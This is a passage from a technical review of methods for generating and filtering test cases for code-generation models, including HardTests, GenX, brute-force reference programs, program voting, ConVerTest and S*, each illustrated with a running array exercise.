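| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with TACO's tests slightly lowered the single-attempt score. Training with HardTests raised it by the equivalent of about one problem, and increased the number of problems solved in ten attempts from 59 to 68. There was only one training run for each set of tests, so the small differences may be due to chance. HardTests generally had higher precision and recall, and the experiment doesn't show which helped.

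Taking the expected output from running code requires a correct reference solution. He and colleagues failed to produce tests for 18% of the 32,500 problems that had a human solution and a suitable format. For 6.6%, every supposedly correct solution was faulty, and for another 5.9%, the agreement check removed all the outputs.

### Correcting and discarding tests

A known solution can also repair tests that a model has already written. In *GenX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write whole tests, ran the inputs on a known solution and replaced the model's outputs with the solution's. If the model wrote [5, 1, 2, 3] → 6 for the array exercise, the repair would change the 6 to 8. They discarded an input only if the solution crashed on it or printed nothing. Over several rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 1.38 to 184.

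Repairing a test, unlike discarding it, keeps the input. This is useful because inputs with hard-to-predict outputs are often the ones that expose faults. But the rule for discarding inputs is too lenient. It would keep the illegal input [5, 1] for the array exercise, since the reference solution doesn't crash on it.

When many programs are thought to be correct, a new test can also reveal that some of them are wrong. In the Meta-led project *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten input generators for each problem and drew 15 inputs from each. They accepted a set of 15 only if at least two verified human solutions gave identical outputs for all of them. The model never wrote an expected output, because they wanted trusted human code, rather than another model's answer, to determine the correct outputs.

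When verified programs failed a new test, the cause could be an illegal or very slow input, a bug that the old tests had missed, or a problem with several right answers. The researchers inspected some cases by hand:

| Problem | Verified programs that still passed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 98.3% | Three of the verified programs had bugs |
| 20 | 92.7% | The new tests found real bugs |
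| 97 | 48.0% | An input broke the problem's rules |
| 67 | 11.8% | The inputs were too slow for most correct programs |

Their filter discards a correctness test if more than 20% of the verified programs time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer. It can remove at most 25% of a problem's new tests for timeouts and 30% of the remainder for other failures. Programs that fail the surviving tests lose their verified status. If more than a quarter of a problem's verified programs fail, the problem is discarded.

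Suppose some verified programs for the array exercise add the three smallest elements, a bug the old tests never exposed. These programs fail the new test [5, 1, 2, 3] → 8. If they make up 20% of the verified programs, the filter keeps the test and removes them. At 30%, it keeps the test but drops the whole exercise. At 45%, it discards the test and the buggy programs remain, unless so many tests expose the bug that the cap prevents their removal. Apart from that exception, the filter keeps a test only when a large majority of the programs pass it.

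In a sample of 257 problems, the average share of faulty programs that passed every test fell from 8.3% to 2.1% when the unfiltered tests were added. But the share of verified programs that passed also fell, from almost 100% to 90%. Chambon and colleagues limited the removals to avoid losing too many problems or keeping only easy ones whose original tests were already adequate.

### A slow program on small inputs

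If a problem has no known solution, a model can often write a program that tries every possibility. It may be too slow for the competition but still give the right output for small inputs. For the array exercise, the program would compare every pair of cuts. There are at most 1,176 pairs, so it could handle any legal input.

He and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, a card game, two rows of letters contain jokers that can each become any of seven letters. The model couldn't solve the problem directly, but it wrote a program that tries every replacement. The program becomes impractical for rows of more than about ten cards, but its outputs for shorter rows were correct.

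For each problem, the model also wrote ten small edge-case inputs and one input of the maximum size. The large input has no expected output, and a program passes if it finishes in time. On 165 problems with 50 sample programs each, He and colleagues compared these tests with those of AceCoder, an earlier method. In AceCoder, the model writes 20 whole tests, and a program by a second model filters out those it fails:

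| Method | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 32.5% | 2.6% |
| Slow program | 17.7% | 2.2% |

Both methods rejected few correct programs, and at nearly the same rate, so AceCoder's filter had apparently removed most of the harmful outputs. The slow program's tests were better mainly because they caught more faults. In one published example, AceCoder's largest input had five main dishes and five side dishes, while the slow program's had 100,000 of each. The timing test may account for much of the gain, but the experiment didn't measure its effect separately.

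This method fails if even small inputs take too long to process or if the model misreads the problem. For the array exercise, a search for the smallest sum of any three elements would return 6 for [5, 1, 2, 3] every time.

### A vote among programs

Sampling several programs and taking their most common output protects against bugs that only a few of them have. *rStar-Coder* (2025) used this for problems that GPT-4o had invented, which had no existing solutions. For problems written by people, it ran the existing solutions.

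The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 16 programs for each invented problem, and the researchers ran them on at least 50 inputs. They kept a problem if at least 60% of its programs agreed on the outputs, or at least 40% if the problem was based on a difficult original. This left about 381,000 of the 1.57 million invented problems.

On 64 problems with known solutions, the most common output was right for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs together, the outputs were right only 12.7% of the time. These figures come from two different models, one of which reasons at length, and written derivations were not tested. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a similar error rate for voting. With eight programs by DeepSeek's R1-0528, the vote was wrong for about 5% of outputs on 500 problems, and accuracy improved as the number of programs grew.

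Voting can work even if most of the programs are faulty, because a faulty program still gives the right output for many inputs. Suppose 12% of the programs for a problem are correct, and the faulty ones are right on 36.5% of inputs, the rate at which faulty programs passed correct tests in the CURE experiments. On an average input, the share of programs with the right output is

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.365 = 44%

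The right output usually gets the most votes if the wrong outputs differ from one another. But the vote is least reliable on the most useful inputs, because when an input exposes every faulty program, only 12% of the votes are right.

Sixteen programs for 50 tests is about a third of a program per test, which takes about as much compute as one derived test did in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Each extra input lowers the compute per test further. A vote over eight derivations, like the one Prasad and colleagues used, would take several times more.

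A vote among programs should work better than a written derivation when the inputs are long, the arithmetic is heavy or the problem needs many tests. A derivation may be better if the model can work out a small case but can't write a reliable program, even a slow one. Qwen3-4B may have been in that position on CodeForces, where it produced more correct outputs than correct programs.

Voting relies on the same assumption as the *CodeT* method of Chen and colleagues, that faulty programs seldom agree by chance. The assumption fails when programs share a misreading of the exercise. If ten of 16 programs for the array exercise add the three smallest elements, they agree on every input and, at 62.5%, meet the 60% threshold. Running them on 500 inputs instead of 50 would not reveal the error. A misreading shared by most of the programs affects every test that could have exposed it, whereas a slip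 in a derivation usually spoils only one test.

Programs written by different people or different models would probably share fewer misreadings than 16 samples from one model. The human solutions in HardTests have this advantage, though people often make the same mistakes too.

### Filtering tests without a trusted program

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) calls it "circularity of error" when expected outputs come from the code under test and repeat its bugs. The paper's alternative, ConVerTest, starts from the problem description and checks tests and programs against each other.

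The model first writes the inputs and function calls without expected outputs. It then completes each test several times, and the most common version wins. Separately, it drafts programs, asks itself questions about each draft, and revises the ones with problems. As in *CodeT*, the method groups programs that pass the same tests, but it gives less weight to the number of programs:

score = tests passed × √(number of programs)

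A program from the best group then serves as the reference solution, and the method discards every test that this program fails. The table shows the share of valid tests at each stage, judged by the benchmarks' real solutions:

| Model and benchmark | Whole test at once | Input first, one completion | Most common completion | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 70% | 76% | 91% |
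| GPT-5-mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 68% | 72% | 86% |
| Gemma 12B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 45% | 51% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini, LBPP | 70% | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| Gemma 12B, LBPP | 38% | 45% | 53% | 84% |

The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. Fault detection, which the researchers measured with small artificial changes to the code, fell by no more than two points.

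Most of the gain in validity seems to come from running the tests on programs rather than from writing them in more elaborate ways. When Taherkhani and colleagues used ordinary first-draft programs to filter tests written all at once, 89% of Qwen3-Coder's remaining LBPP tests were valid, about the same as with the full method. For GPT-5-mini, 80% were valid, compared with 84%. The other steps improved variety more than validity. Without them, GPT-5-mini's LBPP tests covered 65% of the lines of code instead of 91%.

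The method avoids copying a particular program's bugs, but the same model writes both the tests and the programs. Suppose it writes ten programs for the array exercise, of which four are correct and six add the three smallest elements. It also writes 20 tests. Fifteen are correct tests that both kinds of program pass, two are correct tests that expose the fault, and three expect the misreading's output. The scores are:

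| Group | Tests passed | Programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 4 | 34.0 |
| Three smallest elements | 18 | 6 | 44.1 |

The faulty group wins, and the filter discards the two tests that could have exposed it. The share of correct tests falls only from 85% to 83%, but none of the remaining tests can catch the bug.

Many invalid tests come from misunderstanding the problem. Graduate students examined 100 invalid tests and attributed 28% to behaviour the problem didn't require, 15% to misunderstood logic and 12% to misread edge cases. Taherkhani and colleagues expect the programs to expose such errors, but this works only if the programs don't contain the same errors.

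### Choosing programs without expected outputs

Best-of-N selection can work without expected outputs. The simplest method runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that behave alike and picks one from the largest group. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, found that this beat a single attempt by 1 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench for all twelve models they tried.

Their own method, S\*, compares the groups in pairs. A model sees one program from each group and writes inputs on which the two should differ. After both programs run on these inputs, the model uses the real outputs to decide which program is better. For the array exercise, the programs might return 8 and 6 for [5, 1, 2, 3]. Choosing between two outputs is usually easier than working one out, and the model can concentrate on inputs where the programs differ.

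The researchers compared methods of selection on eight programs per problem, after filtering them with the public tests. GPT-4o mini wrote the tests and inputs. Each column is for programs by a different model:

| Method of selection | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| Generated tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
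| Model judges the code | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| S\* | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% |

S\* did best for every model, but it beat generated tests by only 0.5 to 3.8 points, and each experiment ran only once. The paper says generated tests averaged 53.1% and did not improve on public tests. But the four scores for generated tests in its table average 55.3%, which is 1.5 points above public tests alone, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

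The choice of inputs also matters for simple voting. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) relies only on agreement between outputs, whereas *S\** leaves the final decision to a model. In the 2026 paper, inputs from a model trained to find revealing ones worked much better than random inputs and, on one benchmark, better than the official test inputs.

Ouyang and Chen (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, avoid further model calls by using a fuzzer, a tool that automatically alters inputs to reach new parts of the code. They report results as good as or better than those of other methods, with far fewer tokens. However, a fuzzer doesn't take the problem's rules into account. When He and colleagues used one to write tests for 53 programs, it produced so many illegal inputs that only 30% of the correct programs passed. In a vote, illegal inputs could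 split the correct programs into separate groups, since they need not give the same output for an illegal input like [5, 1].
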